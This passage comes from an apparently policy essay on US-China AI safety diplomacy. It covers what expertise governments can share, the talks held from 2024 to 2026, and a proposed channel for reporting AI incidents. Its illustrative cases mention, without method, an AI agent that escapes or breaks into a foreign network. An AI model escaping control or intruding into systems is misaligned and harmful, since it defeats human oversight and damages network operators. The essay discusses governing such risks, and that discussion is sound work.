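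The objections are strongest against sharing people, test questions and methods that make military systems more dependable, and weak against sharing courses, definitions and lessons from civilian accidents. A government can therefore refuse to share most of the first group and still have a good deal to offer. It should also consider whether the rival could easily work out each item alone. If so, sharing it gives away little but may still save the rival months in which an accident could happen.

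### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have so far talked about AI safety much more than they have shared expertise on it. They held their first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country could follow this principle separately, so the agreement did not require either to reveal how its systems work.

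Unofficial meetings have been steadier. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security, and describes a shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. These meetings can build some of the familiarity that Ding considers necessary, but participants cannot make commitments for their governments.

The United States and China resumed official contact on AI safety in 2026, when the governments of Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a May summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks. Before the September meeting, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

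US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Mistrust remains an obstacle, partly because of accusations that China has stolen American AI technology. Chinese state media were more positive, with China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describing "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during talks on trade and the economy.

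By late September the Chinese and US governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). They scheduled the next round for November.

An alert system is a sensible first step by the standards of both studies. A warning that an AI agent has escaped is information, so people who have never met can share it. The rules for sending it are a protocol, the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky. The governments would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. If one reported only attacks that caused damage and the other also reported near misses, the second might soon conclude that it was giving more than it received.

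The channel would be more useful if engineers, not just diplomats, could use it. A diplomat can report that an agent has broken into a foreign network, but the network's operators will want to know how to recognise the agent and shut it out. The answer may reveal how the developer built the agent, so the two governments should decide before an emergency what their engineers may say. They could rehearse with a fictional incident, as Stanford's participants did with a fictional city.
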